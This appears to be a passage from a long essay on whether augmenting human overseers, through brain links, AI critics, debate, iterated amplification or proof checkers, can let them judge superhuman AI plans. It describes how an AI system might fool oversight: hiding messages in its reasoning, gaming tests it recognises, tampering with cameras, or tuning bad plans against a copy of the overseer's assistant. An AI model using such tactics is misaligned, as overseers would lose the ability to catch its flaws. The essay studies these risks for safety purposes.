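Niplav complained in 2021 that nobody had publicly explained what merging with AI would involve, although Musk had founded a company on the idea. Altman uses the term loosely. In 2017 he wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains, or could all become really close friends with a chatbot. Torres quotes him describing the "full-on-crazy version" as uploading our brains to the cloud. For an overseer, merging could therefore mean anything from befriending a chatbot, which leaves her brain unchanged, to replacing her brain with an upload.

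Companies' demonstrations so far look like a new way to use a computer. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, describes a participant in a Neuralink trial for people who can't speak. He called up the AI agent Grok by thought, gave it a task, and phoned his wife using a synthesised voice. That is impressive for someone who has lost their speech, but someone with a working voice could have given Grok the same task. Niplav thinks most merging proposals amount to this kind of faster interaction, and that a person at a keyboard could probably do everything they offer.

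The best replies describe a particular connection between the person and the AI system. Niplav suggests that a linked overseer might follow the system's thinking as it happened and notice signs of trouble, such as an attempt to hide messages in its reasoning. She couldn't learn this from a finished plan. But an advanced system may think in abstractions that have no human equivalent, so she would have to trust something to translate them, just as she would if she read the translation on a screen.

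Another suggestion is to replace the AI system's long-term planner with people who have BCIs, and leave only short-term planning to the machine. This could change whose aims the combined system pursues, since misaligned aims may do the most harm in long-term planning. But people would then make the long-term plans, so those plans might not be superhuman. The company would avoid the evaluation gap by giving up some of what it wanted the AI for.

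### Whose aims would the linked system have?

Musk uses the comparison with the cortex to argue that a smarter layer can serve a simpler one. Niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system and the cortex are not well described as two optimisers with different goals, one smarter than the other. They also developed together in one body and cannot separate. But developers train an AI system before connecting it to a person, and by then it may already have its own goals.

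The comparison is weak even on Musk's terms. When Fridman objected that human will involves more than the limbic system, Musk agreed that people also have "fairly cerebral" goals, such as understanding the universe. If the cortex added goals that the limbic system never had, an AI layer might add some too. Pleasing the limbic system is also different from getting things right. An AI layer that tried to keep the overseer happy might make her feel pleasantly certain about a plan she ought to reject.

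A defender could reply that an AI system might develop alongside one person, learning from her brain for years until it was as well adapted to her as her cortex is. This might work, but it would require training the system to share her aims, which is the alignment problem again. The link would at most supply better data for solving it.

The feeling that a device is part of oneself also doesn't show what the device will do. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash, used an implant to play simple tunes by imagining a keyboard. The piano seemed to her to play itself, as if it "knew the tune", according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*. Her device was carrying out her intentions, yet it felt separate from her. An AI system could presumably feel like part of a person while pursuing other aims. For an overseer, that would be worse than an ordinary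 adviser. She can be suspicious of an argument she reads from the AI system because she knows where it came from, but if the same argument reached her as a flash of intuition, she would think it was her own.

Niplav adds that an unaligned system would have a reason to remove any human who could interfere with its goals, so a merge would help only if the system were already aligned or did not single-mindedly pursue a goal. The same objection applies to Altman's hope that humans and AI would be one team, since merging them doesn't stop them from having different goals. If the AI system could also write signals into the brain, it might use the link to take over the person.

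Altman may partly share that last worry. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) reports that in August 2025 he said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and added "Maybe I want read-only". A read-only link can't write anything into the overseer's brain, so it avoids the most direct kind of takeover. But it gives her little help with a plan she doesn't understand. She could ask questions faster, but she would still have to read and think about the answers.

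### Keeping up with a moving target

Niplav points out that if an implant made overseers twice as fast or twice as smart, the advantage would vanish as soon as AI systems doubled in ability too. People might also slow down any human-AI team, in which case companies that left them out would outcompete companies that kept them in. Musk and Altman want people to merge with AI to keep up, but a merged team that has to wait for its human member may not keep up with AI systems working alone.

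Altman now supports a partial answer to this problem. On 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI can become relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. They did not say where to set that first limit or who would enforce it. Under such a rule, AI development would wait for overseers to improve, so AI progress would not immediately cancel out a doubling of their ability.

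Which human abilities counted would then matter a great deal. If companies could loosen the limits on AI systems because implants had made people faster at giving instructions, the systems would become more capable while overseers were no better at judging their plans.

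## The case for building AI into the overseer's thinking

Researchers who favour amplified oversight think a useful augmentation already exists, and they would rather not wait for enhanced people or implants. An overseer at an ordinary screen can have an AI system search a plan for mistakes, break it into smaller questions, look up evidence and argue both sides. She still reads and types at the usual speed, but this help is meant to improve her judgement.

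*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's safety researchers introduced the term "amplified oversight" because the older term, "scalable oversight", can also mean overseeing a very large number of outputs. The researchers wanted a term for helping a person judge a single difficult output, as the overseer of the successor plan must do.

### Critics, evidence and debate

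The simplest kind of help is an AI critic, a model that reads the successor plan and lists objections to it. The overseer receives the list along with the plan and checks each objection herself. This helps because, as Leike points out, it is easier to confirm a bug than to find one. The flaw in the successor plan takes two sentences to explain, so if the critic wrote those two sentences, the overseer would have a fairly easy check to do instead of a long search.

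A critic model may not be able to explain every flaw it detects. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) distinguishes a model's ability to tell that an answer is poor from its ability to show a person what is wrong with it. Suppose a model gives low scores to 90 out of 100 flawed plans, but can write an objection that a person understands for only 60 of those 90. An overseer who relied on its objections would miss 30 flaws that the model had in some sense detected. She could reject those 30 plans because of their low scores, but then she would be trusting the model's judgment without knowing the reasons for it. Flaws that depend on ideas nobody has had yet seem especially likely to go unexplained.

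An assistant can also gather evidence. Jain and colleagues built one that checks whether a sentence is true. It splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its designers can show a person all of this or only part of it. Someone who sees the quotations without the verdict has to judge more for herself.

How much to show people matters because they can trust an assistant too much or too little. In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist at Google DeepMind, explains that people trust the assistant too much if they do worse with it than without it when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right. An average can hide both problems, since a large gain on easy cases can outweigh a loss on the cases where people most needed to think for themselves.

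In a debate, AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. One would argue that the successor will be safe and the other that it won't, and each would have a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. The overseer also sees the objections challenged, which doesn't happen with a lone critic. But she still has to recognise the better argument, and she has twice as much to read.

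### Splitting the judgement

Splitting the successor plan into parts would hide its flaw, which comes from combining them. Splitting the overseer's judgement is more promising, since some of the smaller questions can be about the combination. She might ask her assistants:

1. Does the code do what the proposal says it does?
2. Did the small models really produce the reported results?
3. Does the method reward good behaviour in general, or only good behaviour on tests?
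4. Could the small models recognise a test?
5. Could the successor?
6. If the successor could and the small models couldn't, what do their results tell us about it?

None of these questions is as hard to answer as whether the successor will be safe. Assistants could answer several of them by reading code or running experiments, and someone with the right answers to the first five would probably get the sixth right too. The hard part is now mostly writing the list. An overseer who had never heard that models can recognise when they are being tested would not think to include the last three questions. If she had an AI system write the list, she would depend on what it included, much as she would if it were teaching her.

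Splitting also creates more chances for error. A serious review of the successor plan might need 100 smaller answers. If each is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the assistants would have to answer each question correctly about 99.99% of the time.

However, many wrong answers would not change the overseer's verdict, and she can reduce errors by asking again. Suppose she puts every question to three assistants and takes the majority answer. If they err independently, at least two will be wrong on about 0.03% of questions, and the chance of getting all 100 answers right rises to about 97%. But three copies of the same model will often make the same mistake, and then the extra answers add very little.

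### Training the next assistant

The overseer can get more from splitting up a problem if each round of work produces a better assistant for the next. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called this iterated amplification. Ordinary training relies on a person to demonstrate a task or judge the results, which fails when the task is too complicated for anyone to judge directly, so they proposed building the training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones.

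Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of the procedure that works by imitation. A person answers a question with the help of a model, usually by giving it parts of the question. Developers then train the model to imitate these joint answers. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the developers train it again on those answers.

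Suppose she always passes ten smaller questions to her assistant, and the first assistant is about as good as one person working alone. In the first round, her answer draws on the equivalent of 11 people, herself included. If each new assistant perfectly imitates her answers from the round before, her second-round answer draws on 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 people, and her third on 1,111. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", an endless tree of people who consult one another. No real system could reach it, because perfect imitation would take infinite data, model size and training time.

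Iterated amplification is attractive partly because, in the ideal case, all the thinking in the tree is human. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would keep human motives, and iterated amplification is meant to achieve something similar without changing anyone's brain. In practice, the person would do less and less of the work. Hubinger notes that the model can answer some of the questions in the person's place, especially those on which it is confident.

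In his version, the person and her assistant also inspect the model for signs of deception each time the developers give it a new target to imitate. This would make the overseer at least as strong as anything the model had learned to imitate. He points out that the model might still become stronger than its targets by finding a more efficient way to do what they do, and that a deceptive model might be able to hide even from a stronger inspector.

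This approach depends on whether people can break down hard problems. If they always can, the tree should be able to solve whatever we want advanced AI to solve. Hubinger worries that some problems may need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. Carlsmith's giant team of crowd workers would face this difficulty with string theory. The original experiments don't settle whether hard problems can always be broken down, because Christiano and colleagues ran them on algorithmic tasks, which are much easier to divide than an argument about whether evidence from small models will carry over to a large one.

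### Christiano's condition

An overseer who is smarter than the system she oversees may still fail to oversee it, according to Arbital's *Informed oversight*. A brilliant examiner can give top marks to an essay copied from a book she hasn't read, because the student knows where it came from and she doesn't. An overseer whose IQ had been raised by 30 or even 100 points could be fooled in the same way.

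Christiano's condition for safe oversight is therefore that the assisted overseer should know everything the system she oversees knows, at least where it bears on whether its proposals are good. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show how she could fall short. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and looks for actions that lead to pleasing pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then in effect know that the happy scene on the screen is false, while the people watching see only the screen. In the successor case, the overseer relies on test scores instead of cameras, and a system could know that the scores are misleading without her having any way to tell.

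In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to state the condition exactly. Call the assisted overseer A and the system she oversees C. We can easily find out what A believes by asking her, but we have to infer what C believes from what it does. For instance, if C plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects Black to win a particular line of play. There may be several reasonable ways to infer C's beliefs, and A has to be better informed than C under all of them.

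"Better informed" can't mean that A is closer to the truth about everything, since even someone who learns a true fact will occasionally be misled by it. Christiano instead asks whom an observer should trust. Let X be some quantity, such as the chance that the successor will behave well only on tests. The observer learns that A's estimate of X is x and that C's is y. A is better informed, in the observer's eyes, if

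E[X | A's estimate is x and C's estimate is y] = x,

where E stands for what the observer expects. If the overseer puts the chance at 5% and the system's behaviour implies 60%, the observer should still say 5%. The full definition is stricter. It requires the observer to go on trusting A after learning almost any simple fact about what A and C believe, and this has to hold for every quantity.

The condition is demanding because A has to account for methods that work even if nobody understands them. Christiano's example is a program that searches through many simple programs for one that labels pictures correctly. The program it finds may rely on patterns that no person has described. But its good record means we should expect it to label a new picture correctly, so A has to be able to reach the same conclusion. Similarly, an AI system that had learned from thousands of training runs might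 have picked up an obscure sign that a model is about to start gaming its tests. The overseer would need to learn that sign, or at least what it implied about the successor.

Whether the condition is met also depends on who is observing. You could regard a debate judged by Alice as meeting it only if you thought Alice knew everything you know. Christiano accepts that engineers at an AI company might therefore trust their overseer when the company's users had no reason to. If C makes a plan to trick A, the condition gives the observer reason to expect the plan to fail, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

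In his view, the overseer A would ideally be only slightly more powerful than the system C, perhaps because A's assistants trained alongside C and could look at C's data and internal workings. But he thought that none of the practical schemes he listed would plausibly meet the condition without some further idea, even if their idealised versions did. Amplified oversight might still improve an overseer's judgement long before it met this condition, but she couldn't rule out that the system knew better than she did about the plan she was judging.

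### Cyborgism

Critics, debaters and trees of assistants all give the overseer something to read after they finish their work. Cyborgism brings the AI system into her thinking much earlier, because she steers a language model as part of her own train of thought. Connor Leahy, who led the AI company Conjecture, coined the term.

Proponents of this approach prefer a model trained only to predict text, without the further training that would make it a helpful assistant. Such a model will continue a document in almost any direction, and they argue that it has no lasting aims of its own. It easily loses track of an argument and often produces false statements. But it can take up any point of view, drop a stale line of thought at once and produce ideas the user would not have had. The user supplies the purpose and keeps track of the argument.

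Loom, the standard example of a tool for this, displays a model's text as a branching tree. The user generates several continuations from any point, discards the bad ones and continues from the good ones. An overseer might write, "A year after release, investigators worked out why the successor had passed every safety test," and ask for forty continuations. Most would be useless, but if one mentioned a model that could tell when it was being tested, she could follow that branch and then check whether the same thing could happen under the real proposal.

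This approach would have appealed to Ashby, since the model generates the candidates and the person selects among them. But the person can select only from the branches the model writes. If all forty branches missed a flaw, the overseer could prune the tree carefully and still miss it. Proponents describe the human as the only one steering, but some early readers of the idea doubted that this was entirely true.

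Proponents admit that most of their evidence comes from individuals' accounts of how they work. They also worry that capabilities researchers could use the same tools, and that recordings of people's choices would help developers train models to make those choices without human input. The idea depended on language models being poor at pursuing goals, and AI companies have since worked hard to improve this. A person who thinks with a goal-directed system has less reason to assume that the goals in the resulting thought are her own.

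### Whether a tool can be part of the judge

An obvious objection to all these methods is that the AI system does the judging and the overseer merely signs off. Engelbart would have answered that the judgement belongs to the person and her tools together. Philosophers have since defended that answer more fully.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in one's head but about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button, so players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. If a player had a neural implant that turned the image as fast as the button does, we would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just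 because it is outside her skull.

Clark and Chalmers's better-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and walks there too. Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

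The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes the claim that outside devices can be part of a person's mental processing from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. A defender of amplified oversight needs only the first claim. If that claim is right, an overseer who has checked a plan with her AI assistants has checked it herself, in the same sense that an accountant who uses a calculator has done the sum herself.

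The thesis also weakens the case for a faster link to the brain. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She recalls things less efficiently, but as long as she can retrieve the address, she still believes it. By the same reasoning, an assistant on a screen could be part of the overseer's thinking even though she has to read what it writes.

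Only some tools qualify. Clark and Chalmers regard three features of Otto's notebook as crucial: he has it with him constantly and rarely acts without consulting it, the information in it is easy to reach, and he accepts that information automatically when he looks it up. He also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, but they are unsure whether this is necessary. The internet of 1998 probably would not have met these conditions for most people. They think other people can qualify too, given a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. For example, a long-married couple might share a memory for names.

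An AI assistant could easily be available whenever the overseer needed it, and she might consult it about every plan. If she automatically accepted whatever it wrote, she would fit the Otto pattern very well, but she would also be showing the over-trust that Bridgers warns about. On this account, questioning everything it wrote would make her a better check on the assistant but make it less clearly a part of her.

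A tool can be part of someone's mind and still be inaccurate. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote down 51st Street as the museum's address. His notebook is as much a part of his mind as Otto's is, but it sends him to the wrong place. They also ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. This question is pressing for an overseer whose AI assistant comes from the same company as the plan, because the company could use the assistant to insert claims that favor the plan.

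An AI assistant also differs from Otto's notebook because Otto wrote his own entries, while the assistant produces sentences the overseer has never seen before. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think this puts generative AI between work that a person directs from within and the outside support that Clark and Chalmers had in mind. They call the result "midtended". The term seems to fit an overseer using Loom, who recognises a thought as the one she was after although she didn't come up with it.

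Clark returns to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he argues that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. On that view, it would be odd to ask overseers to judge without help from machines, since people have always used tools to think. The question would be which tools overseers should use, and how carefully.

### Why keep a person in the judgement?

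Otto's notebook replaces an ability he has lost, whereas the overseer needs her assistant to do things that no human brain does well. Later work on extended minds pays more attention to this second kind of case, and *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes a description of the inner and outer contributions as "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated and complementary". Oversight researchers likewise aim for complementarity, where a person and an AI system together judge better than either does alone.

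Suppose an AI judge is right about 90 plans out of 100 and a person is right about 75. If she is right about six of the ten plans that the AI judge gets wrong, a perfect method for choosing between their verdicts would get 96 right. If she is wrong about all ten, she adds nothing. Her overall score therefore matters much less than which plans she gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) names two requirements, that the errors differ and that someone has a way to exploit the difference.

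One way is what Jain and colleagues call hybridization. Their AI model judges the same sentence 50 times, and its confidence is the share of usable answers that match the most common one. They accept the model's verdict if its confidence is high and ask people otherwise. Applied to plans, this would save the overseer's time for cases where the AI judge's confidence was low, but it would help only if that confidence predicted the judge's accuracy. A judge that had never learned to check whether models recognise tests might approve the successor plan 50 times out of 50, and the overseer would never see it.

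The gains measured so far can be small, as *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports, and AI judges keep improving. Jain and colleagues still expect people to remain necessary, partly because an AI that is better than people overall may do unexpectedly badly on particular problems. A mixed team may also be harder to fool, because a plan that exploits a weakness in the AI judge will not necessarily fool the person.

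Bridgers, Jain and colleagues also argue that people are bound to be the authority on human values, because values change and an AI system can't tell what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. When they posted a summary online, a commenter objected that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently good AI system could predict what the committee would say and use the prediction as its feedback, without the committee meeting. He added that people's answers shift with how a question is framed or what they happen to have been reading, so a committee that did meet might not be much of an authority.

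Bridgers replied that somebody would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, which would take human input. That seems right, though it might take much less human input than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. The argument also helps little with the successor plan. The AI company and its overseer already agree that they want a safe successor. She has to judge whether this one will be safe, and people have no special authority on that question.

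The remaining reason is that AI judges might learn to scheme and sabotage the judging process, so Jain and colleagues would not rely on them fully without better ways for people to supervise them. They grant that people scheme too, but we have long experience of giving people power over critical decisions and guarding those decisions against dishonest people.

Jain and colleagues say that, by default, AI alone will come to outperform teams of people and AI. The main reason left to keep people in most decisions would then be that nobody could be sure of the AI judges. That doubt would justify an overseer's veto over the successor plan only if some of her judgement came from somewhere other than the AI systems in doubt.

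## The case that augmentation only moves the trust elsewhere

Suppose the overseer reviews the successor plan with an AI assistant, the assistant finds nothing wrong, and she approves the plan. Her approval is worth little unless the assistant would have found a flaw if there were one, and she can't know that without knowing a good deal about the assistant. Sceptics think every augmentation has this problem, because the overseer has to trust it, and she gains nothing if judging it is as hard as judging the plan.

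She could ask another assistant to check the one she used, but then she would have to trust the new assistant or find something else to check it. Every further check has the same problem, so she can never verify everything, which philosophers call a regress. Drugs and implants lead to it too, since someone has to vouch for the drug or device, and someone else might have to vouch for that person.

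### Thompson's compiler

The best-known example of the regress comes from computing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture (1984), showed how to hide a flaw in a program so that nobody could find it by reading the program's source code. A program called a compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a machine can run. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers need the existing compiler to produce the next one.

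When programmers want the compiler to accept a new symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11, they write 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. They can then replace the number with a definition of the symbol in terms of itself, because the compiler they are now running already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler inherits the number, even though it no longer appears in the source code.

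Thompson used the same trick to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He compiled the altered source code once and then deleted both changes from it, but every new compiler would still contain the back door.

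Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect anyone from untrusted code. He could have hidden the flaw at a lower level, in a processor's microcode, where he thought it would be almost impossible to detect. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software.

An AI assistant has a similar weakness. The overseer can read its developers' account of how they trained it, much as a programmer reads source code, but the assistant itself is a huge collection of numbers that she can't read. If the developers used an earlier assistant to write or grade the training data, the new one could inherit a blind spot that their account doesn't mention. Iterated amplification carries this risk by design, because it trains each assistant on answers that the previous one helped produce. Thompson had to plant his back door deliberately,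 but a blind spot about whether models recognise tests could arise by accident and persist through many generations of assistants.

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence against Thompson's attack. When he announced it to other security specialists, Evron (2009) pointed out in a mailing-list reply that the chain of trust runs far beyond compilers, "until at some point you take something on blind faith". Wheeler objects to trusting things that nobody can independently verify, but he doesn't think trust is bad in itself. Nobody grows all their own food or builds everything they use, and he considers it a waste of time to complain about that.

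The regress of trust also applies to unaided overseers, so it can't be a special objection to augmentation. Such an overseer relies on her memory and on textbooks she has never checked, and we don't conclude that her judgement is worthless. The more important questions are how often the thing she trusts fails and whether it fails on the plans where she most needs it.

### How often can an augmentation fail?

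A simple model with invented numbers makes this more precise. Let *m*₀ be the probability that an unaided overseer approves a bad plan, and *m*₁ the probability that she approves it when her augmentation is working properly. Sometimes, however, an error in the augmentation coincides with the flaw in the plan, so she misses the flaw. Call this a shared failure, and suppose that it happens with probability *s* and always lets the bad plan through. The augmented overseer then approves a bad plan with probability

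*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*₁.

Augmentation helps only if this is less than *m*₀, which means that

*s* < (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(1 − *m*₁).

Suppose an unaided overseer approves 40% of bad plans and a properly working augmentation would cut this to 10%. Augmentation then helps only if *s* is below 0.30/0.90, or one third. If shared failures affect 20% of bad plans, she approves 28% of them, but if they affect 40%, she approves 46%, which is more than she would unaided.

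| Illustrative share of bad plans approved (40% unaided) | *m*₁ = 0.10 | *m*₁ = 0.01 | *m*₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.1 | 19% | 10.9% | 10% |
| *s* = 0.2 | 28% | 20.8% | 20% |
| *s* = 0.4 | 46% | 40.6% | 40% |

However able the overseer becomes, she will still approve at least a fraction *s* of the bad plans. If *s* is 0.2, making her ten times less likely to err when the augmentation works reduces the share of bad plans she approves only from 28% to 20.8%. Halving *s*, the rate of shared failures, would instead reduce it to 19%. Anyone improving an augmentation that is already fairly good should therefore probably worry more about where it fails than about how much ability it adds.

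The model treats *s* as fixed, but the AI system that writes the plan may be able to raise it by testing drafts on a copy of the overseer's assistant and submitting one that the copy approves. If *s* is 0.2 and the system tests ten bad drafts with unrelated flaws, the chance that at least one gets past the assistant is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Training that rewarded the system for plans the assistant approved would have much the same effect, even if the system didn't intend to deceive anyone.

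The result also depends on what the overseer would have done without help. An unaided overseer who trusted her own judgement might approve 95% of bad plans that are truly superhuman. The limit on *s* would then be about 94%, and almost any augmentation would look worthwhile. But a well-calibrated overseer would reject all truly superhuman plans, good and bad alike, and compared with that policy, augmentation can only let more bad ones through. The company might accept this risk to get the good plans, but it should be aware of the risk.

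Researchers can estimate *s* by measuring how often human and AI errors coincide. This will still be hard for superhuman plans, because somebody first has to know which of those plans are bad.

### Better things to trust

Moving trust is progress when it moves to something simpler than the plan, older than the plan, or independent of the plan's author. People can examine a simple thing thoroughly. Many people have had a chance to find faults in an old one, and nobody could have designed it to suit this particular plan. Independence helps because errors with different causes are less likely to coincide, which keeps *s* low.

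Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack relies on a second, independent compiler. Suppose a programmer has a compiler that may contain a back door, along with its apparently clean source code. She compiles that source code with the second compiler. The result should do what the source code describes, but its instructions will differ from the suspect compiler's because a different program translated them. She then uses this result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the new output should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, while a back door like Thompson's would produce a mismatch. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler.

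Because the programmer uses the other compiler as a check, an attacker has to subvert both. If she had switched to it instead, she would have had to trust it completely. She can choose it after the attack has taken place, and it can contain malicious code of its own, provided that code doesn't affect this test. The test shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. But programmers are used to doing that, and Wheeler's method spares them an almost impossible job.

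The overseer could do something similar with a second assistant from another company, chosen after the AI system had submitted its plan. If each assistant independently has a 20% chance of sharing the plan's flaw, both will share it in 4% of cases. With *m*₁ still at 10%, she would approve about 14% of bad plans instead of 28%. If half of the original assistant's failures also affected the new one, she would approve 19%. Two models trained on much the same text might share even more failures. She also has no test as exact as a bit-for-bit match, so when the assistants disagree about a safety argument, she has to work out which is right.

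By these standards, a stimulant that people have taken for generations is fairly trustworthy. It might make the overseer careless, but probably about all plans, which would raise *m*₁ more than *s*. Genetic enhancement is complicated and new, but at least it is independent of the AI system whose plans she judges. An AI assistant built by the same company as that system may be just as complicated and new, and it may have learned from the same data. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest against amplified oversight and implants that carry an AI system's output. Practical tests of each technology might weaken the argument, but they would have to measure shared failures as well as gains in ability.

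### Proofs that nobody has to read

The clearest case of trust moving to a better place comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it by working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Maier (2026) explained in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper to read, only source code for Lean, the program that checks formal proofs. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping.

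Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, had declared full confidence in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Their confidence didn't depend on anyone having understood the proof's new ideas, which they said they looked forward to seeing explained.

It depended on four checks. Experts had to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. Two comparison tools had to confirm that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers had to accept every step.

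Only the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis needed a human reader, and it is short: every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the computer checks on the rest in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another called con-leche accepted it in just over three.

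Mathematicians therefore had to trust one short statement, the definitions behind it and some checkers, instead of 17 million lines written with an AI system. That is a great improvement, but they still had to trust something. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes this point in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority", and he wouldn't say he knew such a result was true until he had studied it and convinced himself. An overseer can be less strict, because she needs the right verdict, and a sufficiently reliable authority can give her that even if she never understands the plan.

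### What a checked proof leaves to trust

Lean counts a proof as valid only if its kernel, a small program, accepts it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and so did a week-old copy of the proof checker nanoda.

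This was an unusual shared failure because the two checkers had unrelated bugs and the false proof exploited both, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Somebody had already reported and fixed the nanoda bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. The kernel bug also affected comparator, a tool meant to protect users against deliberately misleading proofs, according to The Lean Language Reference's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

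Lawrence Paulson, who has built proof assistants since the 1980s, took the episode as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when your own car breaks down. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He would prefer a smaller kernel with fewer built-in rules, so that there is less to trust. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. An independent checker evidently does reduce shared failures, even if it can't eliminate them.

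Lean's developers have since followed the regress a few steps further. Con-leche, a proof checker for Lean, comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision. But Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so anyone who distrusts the official kernel has some reason to distrust con-leche too. The compiler that builds con-leche might also contain a bug. To guard against this, the developers had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in one language's compiler is unlikely to also appear in the other's.

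None of these steps gives certainty, but each makes the remaining ways to fail narrower and less likely. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have had to pass con-leche, nanoda and the official kernel, which different authors wrote in different languages. The checks were not fully independent, because Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If con-leche had been the only checker, mathematicians would have relied on one family of AI models for both the proof and its verification. Human programmers developed other checkers separately, which is a good reason to keep using them even though con-leche is faster.

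A checker that has served human users well for years may be less reliable against an AI system that is looking for a way past it. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that running several checkers had served Lean users well for many years, with very few serious bugs found. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered a number of them in a short time. However, Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

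Even a perfect checker can't establish whether a theorem means what people think it means. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misworded the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. His version used a form of subtraction that never goes below zero, so that 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. This let the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misworded statement is true. More checkers would have accepted it too, since a misworded statement is, in the terms of the model, a shared failure of every possible checker.

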